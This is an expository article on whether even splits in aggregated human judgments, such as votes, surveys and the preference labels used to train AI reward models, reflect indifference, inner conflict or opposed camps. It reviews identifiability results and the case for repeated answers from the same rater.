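# Telling indifference apart from polarized disagreement in aggregated human judgments

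## What can an even split of judgments mean?

Pollsters, election officials and companies that build AI systems all ask many people for one answer each and then add up the answers. A "rater" here is anyone who gives such an answer, whether a survey respondent, a voter or an annotator (a worker who labels data). When about half of the answers go each way, the raters may be indifferent to which option wins, or they may form two equal camps that badly want opposite things. The totals are the same in both cases, but a coin toss would do the indifferent group no harm, whereas it would give half of the polarized group an outcome they oppose. Philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on parts of this problem long before AI developers encountered it when training systems on human judgments.

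Suppose that 100 raters read a question and two possible answers to it, A and B, and that each rater picks the better answer. Fifty pick A and fifty pick B. (An exact tie is not essential. If every rater tossed a fair coin, A would get exactly 50 picks only about 8 percent of the time, but somewhere from 40 to 60 about 96 percent of the time.) At least six states of the group could lie behind the result:

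- All 100 raters are indifferent and guess. Perhaps the two answers differ by a comma.
- All 100 are in inner conflict. A patient has asked about a grim prognosis, A is gentler and B is franker, and every rater sees strong reasons for each and has no settled view. They pick because they have to.
- Two camps hold strong views, as they might if the question is about abortion and each answer takes a side.
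- Two camps have slight but stable leanings. Fifty raters like short answers a little better, the other fifty like longer ones, and all of them would pick the same way next month.
- The item is unclear and the raters read it in two ways. Half take "better" to mean more accurate, half take it to mean more pleasant to read. Had the instructions said which, all 100 might have agreed.
- The raters answer carelessly. Some may well have a view about A and B, but they are tired or in a hurry and click without reading.

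Real groups will often be mixtures. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case of two equally large groups whose members prefer option A with probability 0.8 and 0.2. With 50 raters in each group, the expected number of picks for A is 40 from one group and 10 from the other, which again makes 50. The figure of 0.8 is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean that four fifths of the group always pick A or that every member picks A four times out of five.

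### Indifference and inner conflict

These two states are easy to confuse because a rater has no favourite in either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes them using the relation "at least as good as". A person is indifferent when they hold A to be at least as good as B and B to be at least as good as A. If they hold neither, their preference is incomplete, meaning they don't rank the pair at all, even as a tie. For instance, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. As the person reflects or learns more, some incomplete preferences can be resolved in only one way, some could be resolved in either direction, and some are never resolved. A rater in inner conflict has an incomplete preference and strong reasons on both sides.

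One practical sign of indifference, according to Gerasimou (2021) in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, is that the person cares neither which option they get nor whether someone else, or a random device, picks it for them. Another is that a small improvement to one option is enough to decide the choice. This sign comes from what philosophers call the small improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but Raz judges that it is not. In the case of the 100 raters, the improvement might be a corrected typo in answer A. Indifferent raters who notice the correction now have a reason to pick A,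 so the split should shift toward A, whereas the correction is too small to decide the choice for raters in inner conflict.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Some think the options have a ranking that the chooser doesn't know enough to find. Others think "better" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". This disagreement matters little for interpreting an even split, because under any of these accounts a chooser can be unable to decide.

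Psychologists reached the same distinction through their questionnaires. From the 1920s on, they usually measured an attitude on one line from negative to positive, with neutral in the middle. Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, illustrate the problem with Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it, a conflict that a "neutral" mark would not record. They review several formulas for the amount of ambivalence, the psychologists' word for holding positive and negative reactions to the same thing. One, from Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995), takes the average strength of the two sides and subtracts the gap between them. A person with five reactions for and five against scores 5 − 0 = 5 and a person with no reactions scores 0, although both could truthfully mark the midpoint of the line.

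Economists commonly assumed that a person's choices reveal a complete ranking, which left less room for a distinction between indifference and indecisiveness. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, relaxed one of the standard axioms of choice and showed that an observer may be able to tell the two apart from a person's choice behaviour. This requires more than one choice per person, and each of the 100 raters made only one.

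### Stability and strength

The six states differ on two separate dimensions, stability and strength of preference. Stability is how reliably a rater would give the same answer to the same item again. Strength of preference is how much the rater cares which answer wins.

| State of the 100 raters | Would each rater repeat the answer? | How much does each rater care? |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent and guessing | Only by chance | Equally about both answers, or not at all |
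| Inner conflict | Often not | Possibly a great deal |
| Two camps, strong views | Almost always | A great deal |
| Two camps, slight leanings | Almost always | Hardly |
| Unclear item, two readings | Yes, if each rater keeps to one reading | Anything from nothing to a great deal |
| Careless answering | Only by chance, or from a habit such as clicking on the left | Unknown; the click says nothing about it |

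How consistently people choose doesn't show how much they care about the outcome. A rater who likes short answers slightly better can pick A every time, for years, and not mind if B wins. A daughter who has to choose between two treatments for her father may change her mind every hour, even though nothing matters more to her that week.

The theory of preference has long distinguished the order of options from the distances between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any numbers that put A above B represent a preference for A, so 2 and 1 serve as well as 1,000 and 1. How much a person prefers A cannot be inferred from the order alone. It requires a separate way of measuring intensity and a scale to put it on.

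Recent work on AI training data is mostly about how stable judgments are. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three possible sources of disagreement: lasting differences between raters, momentary randomness in a rater's own answers, and responses the question didn't allow, such as "no preference". They prove that totals of single, anonymous picks cannot separate these sources. None of the three measures how strongly raters feel, so even a complete account in their terms would not distinguish raters who barely care from raters who care intensely.

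### Forced choices and majority labels

Part of the difficulty comes from the forced-choice format, which lets raters answer only A or B, with no option for a tie, an abstention or "cannot decide". Comparisons of two answers remain common in AI training because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, they are simple and fit naturally with statistical models of choice. But a rater without a preference must still pick one, and Saravanan and colleagues model that pick as a fair coin toss.

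Gerasimou gives a small example of how making people name only one option can do harm. A community of three has to choose between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora find the two plans equally good. If each of them must name one plan, Basel and Cora may both name the playground, which then wins by two to one. This happens one time in four if Basel and Cora each toss a coin. Anna is then worse off than she would have been with the trees, and nobody is better off. If Basel and Cora could have named both plans, the trees would have won.

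Aggregation then removes more information, because many datasets keep only one label for each item, the "gold label", often chosen by majority vote. If 51 raters pick A and 49 pick B, the label is A, just as if all 100 had picked A. If the vote is tied, a tie-breaking rule or one more rater decides. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) complain in *Position* that the major public datasets of human preferences either have one annotator per item or reduce several annotators to one consensus label. In both cases, later users cannot see any split in the judgments.

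Even when the individual labels are preserved, their cause may be unclear. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, name five sources of trouble: error (the annotator did not follow the instructions), ambiguity (the instructions say too little), impossibility (the item contains too little information), subjectivity (the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs) and identity (the wrong kind of annotator answered, such as an AI system in a task meant to elicit human preferences). These can look alike in the labels but need different remedies. Retraining annotators may help with error but not with an unanswerable item. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research describing annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators.

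Two of the 100-rater states fit this scheme badly because it has no category for a rater who reads carefully, follows the instructions and finds A and B equally good, or for one who finds strong reasons for each. Its remedy for subjectivity is clearer instructions and better categories. When there are two strong camps, however, the labels may come to agree because the instructions required one camp to answer against its own view.

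Researchers in natural language processing long assumed that each item has one correct label. The assumption works well enough for whether "learn" is a verb, but much less well for whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no as a reply to "Everything ok?". Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the study of such cases a common name. Human label variation is plausible variation in people's labels, which may arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain, people genuinely disagree, or several options are correct. Slips of attention do not count. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Xu and colleagues trace how attitudes changed over a longer period, from treating variation as noise to discard, to using it as a signal that improves a model, to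 seeing it as worth preserving for its own sake. The term "human label variation" usefully separates mistakes from other variation, but it does not distinguish annotators who are uncertain from those who are firmly opposed.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Human comparisons enter AI systems mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes in stages. Developers first train a language model on good examples written by people. They then show raters two of the model's answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, since people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce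 answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The step from picks to scores needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In the version given by a book with the same title as the survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, the rule becomes:

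chance of A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

When the scores are equal, the chance that a rater picks A is one half. A lead of one point gives A about 73 percent of the picks, two points about 88 percent and three points about 95 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual picks most probable, so an even split fits a difference of zero, whichever of the six states produced it.

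The formula for the scores contains only the chance that a rater picks an answer, although the word "score" suggests a measure of how good people find the answer or how much they want it. A large lead means that the picks are lopsided. If all 100 raters choose the shorter answer out of a mild taste for brevity, they push the scores as far apart as 100 raters who choose it because they find the other answer outrageous.

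*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against treating annotators' picks as ground truth, since two reasonable annotators may disagree and a rater may reward an answer for its confidence even when it is wrong. The usual reward model still gives each answer one score for everybody. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as the attempt to build language models that serve people with different preferences at the same time, instead of fitting everyone to one default set.

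## Can single anonymous answers tell indifference from two opposed camps?

Training a reward model requires only a list of picks, and many datasets contain little else. The answers are anonymous, each rater judged an item once, and nothing links answers from the same rater. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. If indifferent raters and two opposed camps produce the same answers in the same proportions, which of them is present is not identified, and collecting more answers of this kind will not help an analyst tell.

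### One forced choice between two options

Saravanan and colleagues analyse a single question with two answers, A and B. In their model every rater belongs to a stable type, a term that covers lasting values as well as habits of style and ways of reading the instructions. On any one occasion a rater may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference, and the model scores these as +1, −1 and 0. Call a rater's average score over many imagined repetitions the rater's lean. Someone who prefers A nine times out of ten and B once has a lean of 0.8. Three numbers then describe the group:

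- μ, the average direction, is the mean lean of all raters. It runs from −1 (everyone always prefers B) to 1 (everyone always prefers A).
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean across raters. It is 0 if all raters have the same lean and 1 if half of them always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- α, the non-binary share, is the proportion of responses that express no strict preference, whether because of a tie, a refusal or an inability to decide.

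A rater's own wavering does not count toward τ. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups prefer A with probability 0.8 and 0.2. If every member wavers at their group's rate, the leans are 0.6 and −0.6, and τ is 0.36. If each member always repeats their own answer, τ is 1.

With a fair coin deciding for raters who have no strict preference, the chance that a random rater picks A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so anonymous forced choices identify μ and nothing else. The paper's main theorem describes exactly what remains open. For a given μ, every pair of values that meets these two conditions is possible:

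α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A rater who has no preference on a share a of occasions can have a lean of at most 1 − a in either direction. Averaging this over all raters gives the first condition. Since a lean lies between −1 and 1, its square is never larger than its absolute value. The average squared lean, which equals τ + μ², is therefore also at most 1 − α, which gives the second condition. To show that every pair within these limits can occur, Saravanan and colleagues construct two populations with the same μ and α. In one, all raters are alike, so τ is 0. The other consists of firm supporters of A, firm supporters of B and people who never have a preference, which makes τ as large as the limit allows. Mixing the two in different proportions produces every value of τ in between.

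If 70 percent of picks go to A, for example, μ is 0.4. As many as 60 percent of the responses could be coin tosses, and persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.84. If 95 percent go to A, α can be at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19, and if the raters are unanimous both must be 0. An even split leaves the most open. There μ is 0, and the only remaining limit is that α and τ together cannot exceed 1. The corners of this region are three very different worlds:

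| τ | α | What the raters are like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All raters are alike. Each prefers A on half of all occasions and B on the other half. |
| 1 | 0 | Half of the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B. |
| 0 | 1 | Nobody ever has a preference, and every pick is a coin toss. |

An analyst who knew τ and α still could not tell all six states of the 100 raters apart. Indifference and inner conflict both fit the world with α = 1, because the model scores both a tie and an inability to decide as 0. Two camps have τ = 1 whatever the strength of their views, and so do raters who split over what the instructions mean. Saravanan and colleagues warn that persistent disagreement may reflect such stable differences in how raters read the task rather than different values.

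No statistical test on these data can therefore reliably tell two camps from indifferent raters. Suppose an analyst sees an even split and uses a rule that answers "camps" with probability p. The picks follow the same distribution in both cases, so p is the same in both, however many picks are collected. The rule is wrong with probability p if the raters are indifferent and with probability 1 − p if there are camps, and at least one of these is one half or more. An analyst who knows that the answers differ by a comma, or that the question is about abortion, may guess well on that basis, but the even split doesn't improve the guess.

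Saravanan and colleagues also simulated the problem with 512 anonymous picks per question. They tested a rule for choosing between averaging the disagreement away, personalizing the system's answers and asking raters for more information. The rule performed near chance when it used only the picks.

The fair-coin assumption is generous, because raters with no preference may favor one position on the screen. If 40 raters firmly prefer A, 40 firmly prefer B, and 20 have no preference and click whatever is on the left, then A gets 60 picks when it is on the left and appears to have a clear majority. When the analyst does not know about such habits, even μ is no longer identified.

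### Many pairs, one pick from each rater

Real datasets cover thousands of pairs, and a pattern across them might reveal what a single pair cannot. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that such data encode the share of picks each option receives in each pair, however those picks were produced. More pairs therefore give an analyst more of these shares.

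Sometimes all these shares together are still uninformative, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove in a few lines. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as relevance or style. Each rater gives every feature a weight, positive or negative, and an answer's score for that rater is the weighted sum of its features. The rater then picks according to the Bradley–Terry model. Now let half of the raters have some list of weights β and the other half exactly the opposite weights, −β. Whatever lead A has over B for a rater in one half, it has the same deficit for a rater in the other. If one picks A with probability p, the other picks it with probability 1 − p, and the share for the whole group is

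½ p + ½ (1 − p) = ½

This holds for every pair of answers and every choice of β. It also holds if all the weights are zero, which makes every rater indifferent between any two answers. So when each rater makes only one pick, no number of raters or pairs is enough to distinguish total indifference from camps that disagree about everything.

Two camps with exactly opposite tastes illustrate a general problem. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, show that two-option choices cannot reveal the symmetric part of the distribution of tastes, which puts as much weight on any β as on −β. Two populations that differ only in this part produce the same choice shares on every pair of options.

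They also show that the problem disappears if all tastes lie on one side of some dividing line, as they do when everyone agrees about the sign of one feature. In economics that feature is often price, since hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same thing. For answers written by an AI system, it might be factual errors. Raters could choose between a short answer and a long one, with errors gradually added to the long one. If nobody cares about length, the first error should move most picks to the short answer. If half of the raters strongly prefer long answers, many of them will keep choosing the long one until it has many errors. However, this method depends on strong assumptions. The features must vary over an unlimited range, which rules out yes-or-no features, and the raters' tastes and momentary noise must be unrelated to the features of the pairs they see.

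The last condition may well fail, because some pairs are simply harder to compare than others. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment on snacks in which KitKat beat M&M's in 84 percent of choices and M&M's beat fruit snacks in 58 percent, while KitKat beat fruit snacks in only 61 percent. If all three snacks sat on one scale of appeal, the last figure should have been the highest. Perhaps chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But Si shows that people with firm tastes could produce the same figures if 39 percent of them like fruit snacks best, 58 percent rank KitKat over M&M's over fruit snacks, and 3 percent put fruit snacks between the two chocolates. (Within the 39 percent, 23 points prefer KitKat to M&M's and 16 prefer the reverse.)

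Some patterns do rule out one of the explanations. Suppose raters choose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C only 60 percent of the time. If everyone had a firm ranking, at least 80 percent would have to rank A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Firm differences in taste therefore cannot produce this pattern, and Si proves that they still cannot when ordinary noise is added to each person's choices. The pattern can arise, however, if A and C are hard to compare. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, three equal groups with different rankings can explain the cycle, but raters who all share one ranking cannot produce it, however hard the comparisons are. In the snack experiment and in another on the similarity of images, differences between people were enough to explain the departures from a single scale. When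 every pair splits evenly, though, the pattern fits both explanations.

### Choosing one option from three

Asking people to choose among three options can reveal a division that pairwise comparisons miss. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations that rank options a, b and c. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half of the people rank a first and half rank it last, with b and c in random order. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but they differ in how often each option is ranked first. The table adds a third population, in which b is always in the middle.

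| Population | Each pair | First choices among a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| All six rankings equally common | 50–50 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Half put a first, half put a last, b and c in random order | 50–50 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Half rank a over b over c, half the reverse | 50–50 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

Pairwise comparisons can show that half of the raters rank a above b and half rank a above c, but not whether these are the same raters. Asking raters to choose among all three options does show this, because only those who rank a above both b and c will pick a. Option a gets half of the first choices if the two halves are the same people, and none if they don't overlap.

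Ouaguenouni and colleagues collect such information in what they call a plurality matrix. It has a row for every set of two or more options and records the share of raters who would choose each option from that set. Pairwise comparisons fill only the rows for sets of two. The researchers ask how large the sets must be to calculate various measures of disagreement from the matrix. Two of these measures require sets of three.

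An option's rank variance is the average squared distance between the rank each rater gives it and its mean rank. With three options, the rank variance of a is the sum of two terms. The first depends on pairwise preferences and equals 0.5 when every pair is evenly split. The second is 2 × (a's share of first choices − 1/4). The rank variance is therefore 0.67 for the population with all six rankings and 1 for the population that ranks a first or last.

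Divisiveness compares an option's standing in opposed groups. To calculate it for a, take another option b and separate the raters who prefer a to b from those who prefer b to a. In each group, work out a's Borda score, which is the number of other options that a beats on average. The difference between the two scores shows how much the groups disagree about a, and divisiveness is the average of this difference over every possible b. Ouaguenouni and colleagues calculate both measures for 15 options:

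| Where raters place option a | Rank variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Every place equally often | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| 50% first, 50% last | 49 | 14 |
| 5% first, 95% last | 9.3 | 14 |
| 19% first, 19% last, 62% in eighth place | 18.7 | 5.3 |

Divisiveness and rank variance both easily distinguish evenly spread ranks from a group that places a at the two extremes. They differ when the enthusiasts are a small minority. If enthusiasts make up 5 percent of the group, rank variance falls to 9.3, but divisiveness is as high as for an even split because it compares the two camps without regard to their size.

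Neither measure separates the last row from the first, although most raters in the last row agree that a belongs exactly in the middle and two small groups hold extreme views about it. Both rows have the same rank variance, and divisiveness is always two sevenths of that variance when an option's mean rank is in the middle and the other 14 options are in random order. Asking for a favourite among four options does not separate the rows either. Both distributions are also symmetric, so they first differ in how heavy their tails are, and Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that detecting this requires choices from sets of five. They also prove that, for any set size, there are two populations that give the same results for all choices from sets up to that size but different results for sets with one more option.

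Larger sets also require more raters. By the paper's formula, it takes about 960 raters to estimate the first-choice shares for one set of three to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Covering all 455 sets of three among 15 options, with 95 percent confidence that every estimate is that accurate, would take nearly a million raters if each judged one set, compared with about 190,000 for all the pairs.

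### Correlations and the spread of tastes

The overlap that a choice from three reveals is a kind of correlation, and research on random utility models reaches the same conclusion in a different way. These models go back to 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people choose the option they value most, even if they cannot put a number on its value. The values are random because people differ and one person's preferences can vary. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* gives an example of why correlations between values matter: a voter who favours gun control has a reasonable chance of also favouring government-sponsored child care.

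*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the values of all options follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each option and correlations between them. The paper proves that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce exactly the same shares on every pair. In the simplest case, all the averages are equal, and every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. But choices of the best of three options identify both the averages and the correlations, once the analyst fixes an arbitrary zero point and scale. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and the paper shows that no method can do much better.

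In an old puzzle, travellers split evenly between a blue bus and a red one, and then a second, identical red bus arrives. People who prefer blue still take the blue bus, so its share stays at 1/2 and each red bus gets 1/4. A model that treats the values of the three buses as independent wrongly predicts 1/3 for each. The Bradley–Terry model and its extension to larger sets have this flaw.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a result from economics by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari (2012) to their model of raters with different weights. They conclude that one choice among three options per rater is enough to identify how the weights are distributed in the population. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer differ only in length, and raters form two equally large camps. One camp gives the answers scores of −2, 0 and 2, and the other gives them 2, 0 and −2. Each rater picks an answer with a probability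 proportional to the exponential of its score. A rater who likes long answers picks the long one 87 percent of the time, the medium one 12 percent and the short one 2 percent. Across both camps, the short and long answers get 44 percent each and the medium answer 12 percent. Raters who are indifferent to length would pick each answer a third of the time. If raters compared only two of the answers, their choices would split 50–50 in both cases.

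The theorem has several conditions. Besides the weighted-sum scores and this particular form of noise, it requires:

- at least three options in each choice
- features that vary enough across the answers, in every direction around zero
- no connection between raters' weights and the prompts and answers they see
- a distribution of weights without extremely heavy tails (normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify)

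Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters who chose phrases that suited their personality. Two of the three personalities were exact opposites, and each made up 30 percent of the raters. Every rater answered once, and an algorithm tried to sort the raters into hidden types and train a model for each type. With two options per question, the best models for the two opposed personalities predicted their preferences with 51.5 and 55.0 percent accuracy, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With three options, the accuracy was 58.4 percent for both. Models trained on the raters' true types reached 76.0 and 77.3 percent, so the third option helped but closed less than half of the gap.

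Part of the reason may be that identification guarantees success only with unlimited data. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) proves that identification of the taste distribution in this type of model is "irregular", which means that quadrupling the data reduces the error in estimating it by less than the usual half.

### What a third option leaves open

Under some assumptions, choices among three options give no information beyond choices between two, as Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove for two well-known models. One is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to larger sets. Each option has one strength for the whole population, and its share of first choices is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. If every pair splits evenly, all strengths are equal, so each of three options must get a third of first choices.

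The other case is single-peaked preferences. The options lie on a line, such as left to right in politics, and each rater likes options less the further they are from a personal favourite in either direction. With a, b and c in that order, anyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, so the share of raters whose favourite is b equals the share who prefer b to c minus the share who prefer a to b. If raters split evenly on every pair, this is ½ − ½ = 0, so nobody has b as a favourite and the population consists of two camps with opposite rankings.

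An analyst who accepts either model therefore needs only pairwise questions, but the same even splits imply evenly spread rankings under Plackett–Luce and two camps under single-peakedness. An analyst who does not know which model is right should still ask about three options, since equal thirds would contradict single-peakedness and an unpopular middle option would contradict Plackett–Luce.

Some differences between camps also can't be detected by asking raters to choose from three options. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four options. In one population, half of the raters have the ranking A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In the other population, the two rankings are A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Both populations split evenly over A against B and over C against D, but they differ in whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Any set of three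 leaves out one option, so even a full ranking of the three can't show how the two preferences are related, whereas a ranking of all four can.

More generally, if each camp follows its own Plackett–Luce model, rankings of m options cannot always identify k camps when m is 2k − 1 or less. Li and colleagues take this limit from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* by Zhao and colleagues (2016), which also proves that four options are enough for two camps. The theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues use works with three options because it relies on known features that link answers to many different prompts. Without such features, a fixed list of three options is not enough.

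Asking only for favourites makes the problem worse. In Li and colleagues' example, A or B comes first in every set that contains one of them, and C and D split evenly when they are the only options. The two populations therefore have identical first-choice shares for every set. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) traces the general result to Fishburn (1998), who showed that choice shares do not usually determine a unique distribution of preferences.

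Longer rankings and better-chosen options would solve some of these problems, but they would not always separate indifference from firm disagreement. Suppose a survey finds all six rankings of a, b and c equally often. The raters may be indifferent and have ranked the options at random, or they may belong to six equal groups, each with a firm ranking of its own. Both cases produce the same distribution of full rankings, and so the same shares for every pair and for the set of three. Voting researchers would usually call such a result diverse. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) calls an election diverse when votes tend to differ and cover the range of possible votes, and polarized when two groups agree internally but strongly disagree with each other. These terms describe the votes, not the opinions behind them, so a diverse set of votes may reflect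 many firm opinions or none.

The same ambiguity affects results that look polarized. In the example with short and long answers, the medium answer got only 12 percent of the picks. Two lasting camps would produce this, but so would a single group of conflicted raters who each want a short answer on some days and a long one on others. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, in *Dynamic Random Utility*, name both sources of randomness, shocks within individuals and differences across the population, and a single round of choices mixes them. Any distribution of answers a survey finds could come from identical raters who each draw an answer from that distribution at random, or from raters with firm views in the same proportions. Raters with firm views would give the same answer if asked again, while those who had answered at random often would not. A dataset with one answer per rater has no second answer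 to compare.

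## What does asking the same person twice reveal?

Suppose the 100 raters who split evenly between A and B get the same question again a month later. About half of them will switch answers if they are guessing, but none will if they belong to two firm camps. The totals may be 50–50 both times, so telling these cases apart requires linking each rater's two answers, which can be done with an arbitrary code instead of a name. Even a few raters can be informative, since ten people who are guessing will all repeat their first answers only about once in a thousand tries.

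### From switching to persistent disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues prove that two answers per rater identify τ, the persistent disagreement. Score a pick of A as +1 and a pick of B as −1, and let m be a rater's lean (their average score). Assume that a rater's two answers are independent once the lean is fixed, like two tosses of the same weighted coin. The result then takes three steps:

- For one rater, the expected product of the two answers is m × m = m².
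- The average of m² over all raters is τ + μ², because τ is the variance of the leans and μ is their mean.
- The covariance of the two answers is their average product minus the product of their averages, which is τ + μ² − μ² = τ.

Disagreement rates give the same quantity. The product of two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is half of one minus the expected product. For two different raters the expected product is μ², and for one rater asked twice it is μ² + τ. Therefore:

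disagreement between raters = (1 − μ²)/2

disagreement within raters = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

The difference between the two rates is τ/2. When the split is even, μ is 0 and two different raters disagree half the time, so τ is one minus twice the share of raters who switch.

| Raters who switch | τ | A group that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Everyone guesses |
| 20% | 0.6 | 60 raters have firm views, 30 on each side, and 40 guess |
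| 0% | 1 | Two firm camps of 50 |

The middle row has other explanations. For example, it might be that nobody guesses, and all 100 raters have a favourite that they pick 89 percent of the time. They would also switch in 20 percent of cases.

Repeats also don't show how many answers come from raters with no preference. A rater who never has a preference and tosses a coin switches half the time, and so does one who truly prefers A on some days and B on equally many others. With an even split and a τ of 0.6, raters with no preference at that moment could have given anywhere from none to 40 percent of the responses.

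### How many repeat pairs are enough?

Saravanan and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for any group of raters. For a 95 percent chance of estimating τ to within 0.1 on one question, their formula requires about 3,500 raters who answer twice and another 14,000 who answer once. Few projects could collect that many answers for each of many questions.

The ordinary standard error is much more encouraging. With n repeat pairs and an even split, it is √(1 − τ²)/√n, which is at most 1/√n. About 385 pairs give a margin of 0.1 at the 95 percent level, and 100 pairs give a margin of at most 0.2. If 20 of 100 raters switch, the estimate of τ is 0.6, with a margin of 0.16. The single picks add little error because they are used only to estimate μ², and when μ is near zero, an error of 0.05 in μ changes μ² by only 0.0025.

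The guarantee is so demanding because it has to hold for worst-case data and adds up separate allowances for each source of error. In the paper's simulations, at most 64 repeat pairs per question were enough to distinguish questions with a τ of 0.35 from those with 0.02. A developer could therefore collect single picks for most of a dataset and ask for second answers only on a sample of contested items.

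### Stable and random answerers in surveys

Survey researchers encountered this problem decades before AI developers did. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) examined a panel of Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews, but the totals barely moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. Answers four years apart also correlated about as well as answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind should have weakened the correlation over the longer gap.

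Converse proposed what became known as the "black-and-white" model, in which some respondents have a fixed opinion and the rest have none and choose at random at every interview. Under this model, anyone who switches sides must be a random answerer. Those who repeat their answer either have an opinion or happened to choose the same side twice. For a two-option question that splits evenly, the share of random answerers is twice the share of switchers, and τ is the share of people with an opinion.

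Such instability is common. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that when people were interviewed twice, six months apart, only 45 to 55 percent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance. Taken literally, the black-and-white model implies that only about 21 to 36 percent of these respondents had a fixed opinion.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that vague questions sometimes lead people with real and lasting opinions to choose an answer that doesn't match their opinion. This is the other explanation of the 20 percent who switch, in which every rater has a favourite and picks it 89 percent of the time. The disagreement matters because two fifths of the raters have no opinion to represent on Converse's account, while all of them have one on Achen's.

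More interviews can help decide between the two accounts, but more than one might expect. In the example with 20 percent switching, both groups also produce exactly the same patterns over three answers. They first differ at the fourth:

| Four answers from one rater | 60% firm, 40% guessing | Everyone picks a favourite 89% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 65% | 62% |
| Three of one, one of the other | 20% | 32% |
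| Two of each | 15% | 6% |

Zaller and Feldman offer another explanation for the instability. They argue that most people hold several considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer according to whichever come to mind. A respondent who switches answers may therefore have many views on the issue and be torn between them.

In *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability*, Hill and Kriesi (2001) add people who change their opinion for a reason, a group that the original model ruled out. They estimate the size of each group and examine whether the unstable respondents really lack attitudes. Answers to a questionnaire don't directly show which group a respondent belongs to, so Hill and Kriesi use a mixture model, a statistical method that they describe in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior* (2001). It allows each hidden group its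 own pattern of change and estimates these patterns and the group sizes together.

### Agreement within and between raters of text

Researchers who collect labels for text have rarely asked annotators to label the same item twice. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation. When the papers gave a reason for repeating items, it was usually quality control, and none suggested that an annotator's inconsistency might itself be informative.

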